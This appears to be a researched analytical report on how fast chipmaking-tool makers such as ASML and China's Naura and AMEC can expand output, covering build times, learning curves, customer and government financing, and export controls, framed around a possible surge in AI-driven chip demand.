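The cut also falls short of the 41% that ASML would need to reach 110 machines a year in its present floor space. At 15.5 weeks per machine, output would rise from this year's 65 to only about 92, so the company would also need roughly 19% more bays, or more if this year's output already reflects some of the time saving.

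ASML is freeing some of those bays in its existing buildings. Dassen told analysts in July that the company was moving prototypes and research machines out of cleanroom bays that could be used for production, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). He described the gains as gradual, with the pace of output rising every quarter.

ASML sees room to trim its test protocols without losing quality, and Dassen said customers were open to it. Factory test results that ASML (2023) showed at a lithography conference give them some reason to be. The slides plot how closely each machine's layers lined up with those of other machines, and results for one EUV model were around 0.8 nanometres, against a limit of 1.1. When every machine passes comfortably, engineers learn little from testing the next one. If 200 machines in a row pass, the true failure rate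 is very probably below 1.5%, since a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Dropping a test shifts some risk to the customer. A fault that ASML would have found in its own cleanroom instead turns up in the fab, where it takes longer to fix and can idle other machines.

Toolmakers can also save time by doing jobs in parallel. Running two four-week jobs side by side shortens the cycle by four weeks, even if nobody works faster. They can go further by building and testing modules elsewhere, so that technicians need a bay only to join modules that already work. ASML plans a "flow factory" along these lines at its new Eindhoven campus, using methods from car and aircraft production, but the first phase isn't due until 2029.

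### How much of this is experience?

ASML had sold roughly 300 low-NA machines by the end of 2025. Suppose it had built that many when it set out to shorten the build time, and that it builds another 260 by 2028. Its cumulative output would then grow by 0.9 of a doubling (log₂ of 560/300), and a 20% learning rate would cut the build time by 18% (1 − 0.8^0.9). The planned cut is about 30%, which experience alone would produce only at a learning rate of 32%, well above the usual range for complex machines.

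So other things must be contributing, and the obvious candidates are the shorter tests and the extra managers, engineers and money a company puts on a problem once it is sold out. In 2024 and 2025 ASML had little reason to free up bays, because it could build as many machines as customers wanted.

Published learning rates often mix gains from experience with gains from other sources, such as new equipment. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) re-examined the building of American cargo ships in the Second World War, a textbook example of learning by doing. He found that new yard equipment explained much of the gain in productivity, and that the quality of the ships fell as the yards sped up. A takeoff forecast that adds investment on top of a standard learning curve may therefore count some of the gains from investment twice.

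Experience helps more when output grows quickly. By Little's law, the number of bays a toolmaker needs is proportional to output times cycle time. If output doubles every year and each doubling shortens the cycle by 20%, the number of bays has to grow by 60% a year instead of 100%. A new EUV factory takes 41 months to reach full rate, so ASML would need to have about four times its present capacity under construction, instead of almost ten times. That is still far more than ASML is planning.

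If annual output stays flat, the gains from experience slow down. At 65 machines a year, going from 300 cumulative machines to 600 takes more than four and a half years, and the next doubling takes more than nine.

### Steps that can't be hurried

Some steps take a minimum amount of time, even for experienced toolmakers. A vacuum chamber needs time to pump down, a machine has to settle at a stable temperature before anyone can calibrate it to a fraction of a nanometre, and a reliability run has to last long enough to catch failures.

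Suppose experience can't shorten 6 of ASML's 22 weeks. Then 0.9 of a doubling would shorten only the other 16, bringing the total to about 19 weeks, a cut of 13% instead of 18%. To reach 15.5 weeks, ASML would have to cut those 16 weeks by 41%. However many machines it built, the cycle would never drop below 6 weeks, so the same bays could never ship more than 3.7 times what they ship now. The 6 weeks is a guess, but the fixed part must be greater than zero, and ASML's attempt to cut tests, not just speed them up, suggests it is large.

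### What a slump or a hiring rush costs

Manufacturers can also lose experience. Lockheed's output of TriStar airliners swung widely with demand, and Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that the hours needed per aircraft rose again after output dropped. He estimated that Lockheed carried over only about 61% of its accumulated experience from one year to the next.

At that rate, an EUV machine ASML built a year ago would count as 0.61 of a machine, one built two years ago as 0.37, and so on. Based on its yearly sales, ASML's effective experience would have grown only from about 105 machines at the end of 2023 to about 109 at the end of 2025, although it sold 86 low-NA machines in those two slow years. But if it meets its plan, the figure would reach about 211 by the end of 2028, which is 0.95 of a doubling, so forgetting hardly changes the forecast for the ramp. ASML's output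 has been much steadier than Lockheed's was, so it has probably forgotten less than this estimate assumes.

In a fast ramp, most of the new workers have never built the machine. ASML is spending more on hiring and training engineers, according to Jacobs, but the Netherlands is short of workers. In the machine-tool simulation by Anderson and colleagues, new workers were half as productive as trained ones. If ASML enlarged its assembly crews by 40% with such recruits, average productivity would fall by 14%, and the hours per machine would rise by about 17%. Even with the 18% cut in hours from experience, each machine would take only about 5% fewer hours than before the ramp until the recruits had learned the job.

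### New models start the curve again

High-NA EUV is the best example of a new model slowing a toolmaker's progress. In 2022 ASML and Intel announced that high-NA would go into manufacturing in 2025, on a machine able to print more than 200 wafers an hour. Intel did not finish its acceptance tests of that type of machine until December 2025. Two months later, chipmakers were still two to three years from high-volume production with high-NA, as van Gerven reported in *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase* (2026).

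Progress has since sped up. By September 2026 Intel had processed more than a million wafers on high-NA tools and said the tools met its standards for speed and reliability, according to Reuters' *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*.

Even so, ASML expects to ship only four or five high-NA machines in 2026, which would bring total sales since 2024 to about ten. Build times for a new model fall quickly at first, because the early doublings of output take so few machines. Going from 10 machines to 80 is three doublings, which would roughly halve the build time at a 20% learning rate. But production starts very slowly, and a new model may need its own production equipment. Dassen said that Zeiss makes high-NA and low-NA optics with "totally different tools", so neither line's tools can make up for a shortage in the other.

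Low-NA models differ less from one another. According to StatementDog, the next one, the 3800F, is close enough to the current 3800E that a chipmaker can use both on the same layers and notice only the difference in speed. Even so, ASML will build only small quantities of it in 2027. In a takeoff, a toolmaker that cared only about how many machines it built in the next two years would probably freeze its designs, which would leave it with slower and less precise tools later.

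### Faster machines in the fabs

New models are worth the disruption because each one prints more wafers than the last. The rated speeds of ASML's low-NA scanners show how much new models have increased output.

| Model | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|
| 3400C | about 136 |
| 3600D | 160 |
| 3800E, as first planned | over 195 |
| 3800E, today | 230 |
| 3800F, due in 2027 | 260 |

The first three figures follow from an older roadmap described by SemiWiki, and the last two come from the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. The ratings assume a fairly small dose of light per wafer. Layers that need more light take longer, so fabs often get less than the rated speed. The older roadmap planned a successor to the 3800E for around 2025, at more than 220 wafers an hour. What seems to be the same machine is coming two years late, but it will be faster than planned.

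Between the 3600D, which first shipped in 2021, and the 3800F, rated speed will have grown by about 8% a year. Early gains were much larger because the light source started out so weak. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. In 2016 an in-house machine processed 1,350 wafers in a day, or about 56 an hour. Brighter sources are coming, but Jacobs expects them to take years to deploy fully.

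A toolmaker can also sell some of this speed as upgrades to machines that fabs already own. Upgrading 100 scanners from 160 to 220 wafers an hour adds as much printing capacity as 26 new machines that print 230 an hour. That is almost a third of the 85 low-NA machines ASML plans to ship in 2027, and the upgrades don't use any assembly bays. Dassen described upgrades as "pretty fast incremental capacity" for customers who have run out of floor space.

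ASML offers upgrades for every version of its low-NA EUV and immersion machines. Customers have asked it to develop new upgrades faster, and it plans to release these in 2027 and 2028. By October ASML expected revenue from service and upgrades to grow by around 50% in 2026, up from its July forecast of more than 30%. ASML also has a commercial reason to keep raising speeds, since Dassen said customers have historically paid for extra throughput but received improvements in precision free, so prices have tracked speed closely.

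Immersion scanners are getting faster too, and ASML's main models are due to reach 330 wafers an hour in 2027. As scanners speed up, the machines that check the printed wafers need to keep up. ASML's newest YieldStar, which measures whether printed layers line up, is 60% more productive than its predecessor. Fouquet said that without gains like that, measurement would itself become a capacity problem.

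## Can chipmakers and governments buy faster expansion?

Outside money can get a toolmaker or its suppliers to start expanding sooner, and it can pay for work that separate crews can do at the same time. It has rarely shortened any single long job. Chipmakers and governments have rarely paid for spare capacity, and most of their money has gone into research or into influencing which country gets a factory.

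### Who loses if demand falls

| Form of money | What the payer does | Who loses in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Customer pays part of the price when it orders | Customer, up to the size of the deposit |
| Binding long-term order | Customer must take the tools or pay for them | Customer, while the contract runs and it stays solvent |
| Equity stake | Customer buys shares in the toolmaker | Old and new shareholders together |
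| Paid research | Customer pays to develop a new tool | Customer, if nobody ends up wanting the tool |
| Loan | Lender advances the cost of a factory | Toolmaker, unless it goes bankrupt |
| Subsidy | Government pays part of a factory's cost | Taxpayers for their part, toolmaker for the rest |

A loan does the least to overcome a toolmaker's caution, because the toolmaker owes the same amount whether the factory is busy or empty. ASML doesn't need one anyway. According to Webull's transcript, it held €7.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, after buying back about €1.1 billion of its own shares that quarter. A small parts maker might need a loan, but the debt would make a year like 2023 more dangerous.

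Payments that cover idle capacity work better. The parts supplier in the earlier example earns 2 on a busy production slot and loses 2 on an idle one, so it should build only if the chance of using the slot is above 1 in 2. If a customer agrees to pay 1.5 whenever the slot is idle, the supplier's loss falls to 0.5, and it should build if the chance is above 1 in 5.

Deposits give a toolmaker limited protection because each one covers a single machine. A customer that has paid a deposit on a scanner for 2027 has not committed to buying another in 2030, when the toolmaker will still have the production slot and the crew.

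### ASML's 2012 co-investment programme

In 2012 ASML was developing two expensive technologies at once, EUV and machines for 450 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of the 300 mm wafers that fabs use today. In July ASML (2012) offered its largest customers up to 25% of its shares if they also paid for research from 2013 to 2017. Intel joined immediately, and TSMC and Samsung followed in August.

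| | Stake | Paid for shares | Paid for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.51bn | €829m |
| TSMC | 5% | €838m | €276m |
| Samsung | 3% | €503m | €276m |
| Total | 23% | €3.85bn | €1.38bn |

ASML passed all €3.85 billion from the share sale to its other shareholders (ASML, 2012), so none of it paid for research or factories. The new shares carried almost no voting rights, and ASML capped any one customer's holding at 19.9% for six years. The shares probably served mainly to let the customers profit if their research funding made ASML more valuable. It did, and all three later sold their shares at a gain.

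The research money mattered more. It came to €276 million a year, which could raise ASML's research budget of about €155 million a quarter by some 45%. Intel also promised to order 450 mm and EUV tools in advance. None of the three chipmakers bought exclusive rights. When TSMC joined, ASML (2012) repeated that the technologies "are not restricted to our Co-Investment partners".

Intel set aside €553 million, two-thirds of the research money it committed to ASML, for machines that process 450 mm wafers. ASML hoped to have prototypes as early as 2015, but it paused the work at the end of 2013 because chipmakers no longer seemed to want the machines. The industry still uses 300 mm wafers.

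The programme made only a vague promise to speed up EUV technology "beyond this current generation", with results due in the second half of the decade. In October 2012, ASML (2012) said that 11 new EUV machines, due to ship in 2013, would help customers bring EUV into volume production by 2014. Samsung began volume production with EUV in late 2018 and TSMC in 2019, four to five years after that target. Intel, which paid the most, began in 2023.

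The delay came mostly from the light source, which ASML said in 2012 was limiting its machines' productivity. Engineers had to make a laser hit about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second without spoiling the mirrors nearby. They did not demonstrate the 250-watt source that chipmakers wanted until 2017.

Nobody knows how late EUV would have been without the programme. Nikon also built EUV prototypes but dropped the effort, so the customers' commitment may have had more effect on whether EUV arrived at all than on when. The programme is weak evidence about capacity, since ASML had no finished EUV product to make in volume and nobody was paying it to build factories.

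### Cymer and Zeiss

In October 2012, ASML agreed to buy Cymer, the Californian company that made its light sources, for about €1.95 billion, mostly in ASML shares. The deal closed in May 2013. ASML said the co-investment programme had made the purchase easier. It could now put its own people and money into the light source without negotiating over who would benefit, but it would also bear Cymer's losses if EUV failed. The light source still took four more years to reach 250 watts.

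ASML's 2016 deal with Zeiss is the closest precedent for a buyer paying for a supplier's plant. ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT, the chip-optics business, and promised about €760 million more over six years, with roughly €220 million for research and €540 million for capital spending and other investments in the supply chain. The two companies wanted optics for high-NA EUV, which they expected in the early 2020s.

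ASML shipped the first high-NA machine seven years after the deal. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced Intel's first use of the technology in volume production, almost ten years after the deal. Even a buyer that paid early for the right things waited that long, but most of the time went into inventing the machine rather than making more of an existing one.

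ASML could justify paying for Zeiss's equipment because it is the main buyer of Zeiss's chip optics. A supplier like VAT, which sells valves to many toolmakers, would have more trouble finding a customer to fund its expansion, since any toolmaker that paid for a new valve factory would also be helping its competitors.

### Deposits and early orders in 2026

Customers have taken on much more of the risk in the current boom. ASML's record bookings at the end of 2025 were almost twice the €6.85 billion that analysts expected, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Investors Press Executives on Outlook Despite Bookings Beat* (2026). Analysts were already asking whether ASML could expand fast enough to fill them.

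Morningstar credits the down payments for the expansion, but ASML's explanation differs a little. In July its managers cited customers' commitments, strong orders and forecasts reaching several years ahead, without singling out deposits. Fouquet said the orders already in hand for 2028 had "invited us very strongly" to look into another 30% increase. Both accounts could be right, because a deposit makes an order more believable.

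ASML was still not building far ahead of demand. On the day it announced the 30% increase for 2027, it was close to selling all of that year's EUV output, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*. The customers' money seems to have let ASML expand to match its order book, but it did not get ASML to build slots that nobody had ordered.

ASML has also been turning down orders for 2029 and 2030. Dassen told analysts that he did not want to sell out those years to three customers and then have to turn away a fourth. ASML also wanted to check whether customers would be ready for the machines and whether it could deliver them. If ASML were held back mainly by fear of a slump, it would have welcomed those orders.

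ASML may not need much insurance. In Morningstar's pessimistic case, sales stall for two years after the expansion and ASML earns €57 a share in 2029, 17% less than the €69 Morningstar expects for 2028. That would hurt shareholders but not threaten the company. Its suppliers have thinner margins and face more risk.

There is less evidence of deposits at the other large toolmakers. Applied Materials gets forecasts from its biggest customers, but these protect it less than deposits would, because a customer can revise a forecast without losing money.

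### Public money outside China

| Country | Money | Purpose | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | €2.5bn, announced in 2024 | Housing, transport, power and training around Eindhoven | ASML is expanding there, with the first phase due in 2029 |
| United States | Tax credit of 25% of investment, raised to 35% from 2026 | Factories for chips and for chipmaking tools | Lowers the cost of building; no clear effect on tool output yet |
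| Japan | Up to a third of investment, including about ¥11bn for Canon | Tools, parts and older kinds of chips | Canon opened a new lithography plant in 2025 |
| South Korea | ₩26tn package in 2024, of which ₩17tn in loans | Mainly chipmakers, with a fund of about ₩1tn for suppliers and chip designers | Korean fabs still import most of their tools |

The Dutch government offered the money after ASML complained about crowded roads, scarce housing and limits on hiring foreign workers, though it did not go to ASML directly. The money probably helped to keep the expansion in the Netherlands, but the permits and zoning changes that the authorities granted in 2026 sped up the expansion more than another billion euros would have.

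The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, and nearly all of it went to chipmakers. In a tool shortage, grants like these mostly change which country's fabs get the available tools. In 2024 the Commerce Department turned down Applied Materials' request for help with a multibillion-dollar research centre in Silicon Valley, and the company carried on building it. In December 2025 the department agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, a start-up developing a new kind of EUV light source. That investment may lead to a future machine, but it won't add scanners in the next few years.

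Canon's plans for its new plant were public by late 2022, so the subsidy may have made the project cheaper without making it happen earlier. The plant took almost three years to open, even though it makes much simpler machines than ASML's.

Two older programmes suggest that subsidies work best when customers are ready to buy. Between 1976 and 1980, Japan's government paid about ¥30 billion of the roughly ¥70 billion cost of a joint research project with its chipmakers. The project gave Nikon and Canon early support for lithography machines, and Japanese chipmakers helped make the two companies market leaders by the late 1980s. In the United States, chipmakers set up a research consortium called Sematech in 1987, and they and the government each contributed about $100 million a year. Sematech backed the American lithography company GCA, whose new machine performed well, but chipmakers had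 already settled on Japanese tools, and GCA closed in 1993.

### Could AI companies pay for idle capacity?

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI forecaster Romeo Dean, argues that capital is abundant compared with what chipmaking needs. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, and roughly a fifth of its capacity served Nvidia. That fifth cost $6 billion a year, and Nvidia was on course to turn it into $200 billion of revenue in 2025. One year of Nvidia's revenue nearly matched what the five largest toolmakers had spent on research and capital projects in 25 years.

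Patel and Dean argue that buyers with so much at stake could pay upstream companies to expand. Makers of ordinary data-centre equipment hesitate to expand because their factories need 10 to 30 years of steady demand to pay off, and they have lost money on earlier booms. A buyer could offer such a company a few years of very high margins, so that it recovers the cost of the factory before the boom ends.

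Expanding toolmaking capacity costs little compared with AI infrastructure spending. ASML expected its 2022 expansion to cost it and its suppliers a combined total of about €4.5 billion. That is around $5.4 billion, or 1.3% of the $400 billion that Patel and Dean give for one year of American spending on AI infrastructure.

Crews and parts cost more than buildings, so a stricter test includes them. ASML expects 2026 sales of €44–45 billion and a gross margin of around 56%, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Producing and servicing everything it sells therefore costs about €20 billion ($23 billion). If ASML had the capacity, AI companies could pay it to make a second year's output and put the machines in storage for about 6% of that $400 billion. Keeping the capacity idle would cost less because it would use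 up no parts. All the wafer fab equipment sold worldwide in 2025 would come to 29% of the $400 billion, even at full price.

Even if the industry can afford faster expansion, it still has to work out who should pay. Nvidia buys chips from TSMC, which buys scanners from ASML, which buys mirrors from Zeiss, so an AI company that wanted more mirrors would have to make a deal with a company several steps up its supply chain. Its competitors would also benefit unless it could reserve the extra machines for itself. The three companies that paid in 2012 were among ASML's biggest customers and expected to use the results directly. TSMC has less reason to pay now, because it said in July that equipment would not hold back its expansion, and extra scanners might go to Samsung or Intel.

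Suppliers also have to believe that an AI company would keep a promise to pay for an idle factory. The payment would come due after AI demand had collapsed, when the company could least afford it. Khaleej Times reports that the cost of insuring against defaults in the American technology sector reached a record in October 2026. Paying cash in advance, or high prices from the first delivery, would avoid this problem.

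### What money can't hurry

By the earlier estimates, a new etcher factory needs about 22 months to reach full rate and a new EUV factory about 41, even if the buyer ignores cost. In the meantime, money can buy extra shifts, converted buildings and upgrades to machines already in fabs. It does less to shorten tests, which make up a large part of ASML's factory work, according to Dassen in ANP's *ASML breidt productiecapaciteit uit om aan grote vraag te voldoen*.

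Money spent before a takeoff would speed up expansion more than money spent once it has begun. Buyers could pay now for land, permits, power connections and finished but empty buildings. The earlier estimates include 11 months for these steps at an etcher factory and 19 at an EUV factory, so having them ready looks like it would save a lot of time.

The actual saving would be smaller, because hiring and training take 6 to 12 months and normally overlap with construction. Empty buildings alone would save an EUV factory perhaps 7 to 13 months and an etcher factory 5 at most. To save the full time, the buyer would also have to pay for trained crews before they had orders to fill. Toolmakers could keep those crews in practice by rotating them through operating factories.

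## What does China's state-funded equipment industry show about capital-driven growth?

China has given its toolmakers state money for more than a decade, and it now presses fabs to buy their machines. Four of the leading Chinese toolmakers together grew by about 44% a year between 2018 and 2024. Lam's growth averaged 28% a year in its best three years, excluding recoveries from slumps. But the Chinese companies grew mostly by replacing foreign tools that engineers already knew how to make. China has been trying to make lithography tools for longer, with much less success.

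### What the state put in

The main channel is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in Chinese chip companies.

| Phase | Size | Money for toolmakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about ¥139bn ($22bn) | About 6% went to equipment and materials companies together |
| 2019 | about ¥204bn ($29bn) | Most of the fund's investments in toolmakers came from this phase |
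| 2024 | ¥344bn ($47–49bn) | Chinese analysts expect equipment, especially lithography, to be a priority |

The last two entries in the right-hand column come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Toolmakers got little of this money directly at first. They shared 6% of the first phase, about ¥8 billion, with makers of wafers and chemicals. Most of the money paid for fabs, which mainly bought foreign tools. In 2021, seven years after the fund began, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 8% of the country's chipmaking equipment, according to Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026).

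Local governments invested too. In 2013 the city of Tianjin and an arm of Tsinghua University set up Hwatsing, which makes tools that polish wafers flat. In 2016 a Beijing city investment company bought Mattson, an American maker of tools that strip photoresist off wafers. Also, toolmakers that qualify pay no corporate income tax in their first two profitable years and half the standard rate in the next three.

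Pressure on fabs to buy Chinese tools came later. In December 2025 Reuters reported, in an article that SoylentNews reposted, that officials were approving new chip capacity only if at least half of the equipment was Chinese. China hasn't published such a rule, and Reuters relied on three unnamed people. YMTC, a big flash memory maker, plans to buy up to 70% of the tools for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026).

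A quota makes a toolmaker more likely to use a new production slot, but it doesn't compensate the toolmaker if the slot goes unused. It also gets new tools into working fabs, where their makers can find faults. A former Naura employee told Reuters that Chinese fabs used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance".

### How fast the toolmakers grew

Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, sells etchers, deposition tools, furnaces and cleaning tools. AMEC mainly sells etchers, Piotech sells deposition tools, and ACM Research sells cleaning tools. ACM's shares trade in New York, but most of its business is in China. The companies report these sales in their accounts.

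| | Naura | AMEC | Piotech | ACM Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ¥3.3bn | ¥1.6bn | ¥0.07bn | $75m |
| 2019 | ¥4.1bn | ¥1.9bn | ¥0.25bn | $108m |
| 2020 | ¥6.1bn | ¥2.3bn | ¥0.44bn | $157m |
| 2021 | ¥9.7bn | ¥3.1bn | ¥0.76bn | $260m |
| 2022 | ¥14.7bn | ¥4.7bn | ¥1.7bn | $389m |
| 2023 | ¥22.1bn | ¥6.3bn | ¥2.7bn | $558m |
| 2024 | ¥29.8bn | ¥9.1bn | ¥4.1bn | $782m |
| Growth per year, 2018–2024 | 44% | 33% | 97% | 48% |
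| Third quarter of 2026, against a year earlier | 1% | 17% | 2% | 37% |

These companies are still small, with combined 2024 sales of about $6.8 billion, less than a quarter of ASML's. Applied Materials grew almost as fast as Naura from a similarly low base without a state fund. Its sales were $567 million in fiscal 1990, slightly more than Naura's in 2018, and grew by 40% a year for the next five years. Naura grew by about 42% a year in dollars.

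Much of the growth in Chinese toolmakers' sales came from taking customers away from foreign toolmakers. Yole Group estimates that China's equipment market grew from $30.0 billion in 2021 to $46.7 billion in 2025, or 11.7% a year. Over the same period, Chinese toolmakers' share of that market rose from 8% to 23.2%, so their sales rose from about $2.4 billion to $10.8 billion, or 46% a year. If their share had stayed at 8%, they would have sold only $3.7 billion in 2025.

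A company can't keep growing by gaining market share forever, because its share can't pass 100%. Yole expects the domestic share to reach 39% in 2030. On that forecast, even if the market keeps growing by 11.7% a year, Chinese toolmakers' sales would grow by about 24% a year until 2030, roughly half the recent pace.

### The slowdown of 2026

Demand in 2026 was stronger than any quota could have created. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM memory, forecast revenue for the first nine months at more than eight times the previous year's. Yet all four toolmakers grew more slowly in the third quarter than the global toolmaking industry, whose billings rose by 45%.

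Part of the reason is accounting. Piotech takes three to six months to deliver a tool after the order, and customers typically take another three to 24 months to test it before the toolmaker can book the sale, according to *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026). Much of the revenue in the third quarter of 2026 therefore came from orders placed in 2025 or earlier. Piotech's growth also looks weak because the same quarter of 2025 was unusually strong.

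But Naura also said that shortages of certain materials were straining some deliveries. AMEC had more than ¥18 billion of orders in hand, over a year's sales, and its main products had no free delivery slots until 2027. At ACM, orders through September were up 147%, while third-quarter shipments rose only 31%, according to Benzinga's *ACM Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). ACM ships tools before customers finish testing them, so the accounting lag can't explain that gap. ACM's growth in shipments is close to the 30% a year that ASML plans, though one quarter at one company is weak evidence.

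By AMEC's own count, its machines had more than 8,800 reaction chambers, the sealed vessels in which an etcher processes wafers, in volume production at the end of June 2026 (聯合新聞網, *中微攻蝕刻設備 大突破*). Three months later, the count was more than 9,300 (杨, 2026, *中微公司前三季营收首破百亿，净利暴涨超241%*). At that pace, AMEC's installed base would grow by about 25% a year.

Growth has also become more expensive. Naura's gross margin fell from 41.4% to 39.4% in the first nine months of 2026, partly because it gave big customers discounts to win market share. Its net profit had already slipped in 2025, after more than doubling in the previous two years, according to 凤凰网's *北方华创2026年Q3净利润达53.92亿元，接近去年全年水平* (2026).

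### Which tools Chinese fabs buy at home

Estimates of the domestic share differ widely. *China Semicap*, a report from the broker Bernstein (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), puts it at 21% in 2025, up from 16% in 2024. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) puts it at 35%, up from about 25%. The higher figure may be based on the number of machines instead of their value, which would give a larger share because Chinese tools are mostly of the cheaper kinds.

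The table compares Bernstein's figures for each type of tool with higher estimates. The 50% for cleaning comes from the Reuters article, and the other higher figures come from Bits&Chips' *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*.

| Tool | Domestic share, Bernstein | Domestic share, higher estimate | Growth of Chinese makers' sales in 2025, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
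| Cleaning and resist removal | – | about 50% | 8% (cleaning) |
| Dry etch | 31% | over 40% | 37% |
| Deposition | 27% | over 40% | 67% |
| Ion implantation (doping) | 13% | – | 86% |
| Inspection and measurement | 10% | 25% | 63% |
| Lithography | among the lowest | 18% | little progress |

Chinese toolmakers' sales grew slowest in cleaning, where they already had a large share, and fastest in ion implantation, where they had almost none. This is what we would expect if a low base explained much of the growth. Lithography is the exception, with a low base but no growth.

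The 18% for lithography is probably too high. CSET gives the Netherlands 79% of the world's lithography market in 2024 and Japan 17%, which leaves 4% for all other countries. Chinese fabs bought more than a third of ASML's systems by value that year. If they had bought 18% of their lithography tools from Chinese toolmakers, China would have had about 6% of the world market, more than the 4% left over. The 18% may be a share of machines rather than of spending, or it may include the simpler scanners that chip-packaging plants use.

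Even within deposition, Chinese toolmakers do much better with the easier tools. In 2024 they held about 10% of the world market for physical vapour deposition, which coats the wafer with material knocked or evaporated off a solid, and 7% for chemical vapour deposition, which grows films from reacting gases. They held less than 1% for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time.

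Etching was easier to enter than lithography because several foreign companies already made good etchers and had trained many engineers. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports that AMEC's founders had worked at Lam and Applied. Unless export controls stop it, a new etch company can also buy vacuum valves and power supplies from firms that sell to the whole industry, while nobody sells optics like ASML's on the open market.

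AMEC's success doesn't depend only on protection. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC uses AMEC's etchers on its 5 nm and 3 nm production lines, among the most advanced in the world, although Bits&Chips says the 5 nm tools had only entered testing at TSMC. TSMC is in Taiwan and has no quota to fill, so even its decision to test the tools suggests they are good.

### Lithography

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been working on scanners since 2002. CSET finds that it has reached only 4% of the market for i-line tools, which are older and use a longer wavelength of light than DUV. In September 2024 China's industry ministry listed a domestic DUV scanner that could align layers to within 8 nanometres, compared with about 0.8 for ASML's EUV machines. A year later the Financial Times reported that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing a more advanced immersion scanner from a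 Shanghai start-up called Yuliangsheng.

The boldest claim is that China has built a prototype EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a machine, finished in early 2025, that fills most of a factory floor in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reported that it produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

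Former ASML engineers helped build the prototype, some under false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The team used parts from older ASML machines, bought second-hand, and from Nikon and Canon tools. A toolmaker can't build 50 machines a year from salvaged parts. A state optics institute in Changchun is developing the mirrors but is still behind Zeiss in precision.

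These details come from a single Reuters investigation that relied on unnamed people, and the other accounts repeat it. The laboratory is secret, and neither Huawei, which coordinates the project, nor the ministries responded to requests for comment. The prototype probably exists, since Reuters had several sources. The dates are much less certain, and they refer to the first working chips, not to volume production. ASML's EUV machines took about eight years to go from the first pre-production models to volume production, though a Chinese team would have the advantage of knowing that the design works.

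In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of 15 watts and expects to take three to five years to commercialize it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The 15 watts appears to be the power at the source, before losses on the way to the wafer, so the useful power would be lower. The light sources in ASML's early machines produced up to 11 watts in 2012, and ASML's sources reached 250 watts five years later.

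### What besides money drove the growth?

Export controls probably did more for Chinese etch and deposition companies than the first phase of the fund. After the United States tightened its restrictions in 2022 and 2023, Chinese fabs had to work with domestic suppliers. Hwatsing and a few smaller rivals raised China's share of the world market for polishing tools from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. Piotech gained nearly all of its share in chemical vapour deposition between 2022 and 2024. The fund's second phase could also have contributed to these gains, because its investments began around 2020 and a new tool takes years to develop and test.

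Foreign toolmakers also sold more in China during these years. Lin and colleagues find that ASML's Chinese sales grew by 32% a year between 2018 and 2024, about as fast as AMEC's total sales, without help from the Big Fund. Some of those purchases were stockpiling ahead of export controls. Tokyo Electron's sales in China grew by 25% a year, compared with 15% for Lam and 12% for Applied, which suggests fabs were trying to avoid American suppliers more than other foreign ones.

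Chinese toolmakers also had cheaper staff. AMEC says its sales per employee match those of the leading foreign toolmakers, at less than half the cost per employee. It spent about 31% of its revenue on research in the first nine months of 2026 and says it can now develop a new tool in two years or less, according to 每日经济新闻's *中微公司：第三季度净利润同比增长159%* (2026). A toolmaker in the Netherlands, where engineers are scarce, couldn't easily copy this.

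The growth was less self-sufficient than it looks, because Chinese toolmakers have relied on foreign valves, power supplies and ceramics. Part of their output therefore used the capacity of the same suppliers that serve Lam and Applied. In December 2024 the United States added Naura, Piotech and ACM's Shanghai subsidiary to its Entity List, which means American companies need a licence to supply them. Chinese parts makers are still catching up. China issued its first quality-management standard for chipmaking equipment and components only in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness* (2026).

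Corruption makes it hard to work out how much growth each yuan produced. In 2022 Chinese investigators detained Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund, and several people at the company that managed its money. Some local spending was also wasted. HSMC, a Wuhan chip factory backed by a district government, collapsed before it had made any chips. A better-run programme might have achieved the same growth for less money, but probably not much sooner, because fabs were still buying foreign tools for most of the fund's first decade.

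### What this means for a takeoff

China's record is good evidence that new companies can copy well-understood tools and then grow by 30–50% a year for several years if fabs buy their machines and give them a chance to fix problems. In a takeoff, chipmakers in other countries could support similar growth by promising orders to new makers of etchers, deposition tools and cleaning tools, though they would have to accept more faulty wafers at first.

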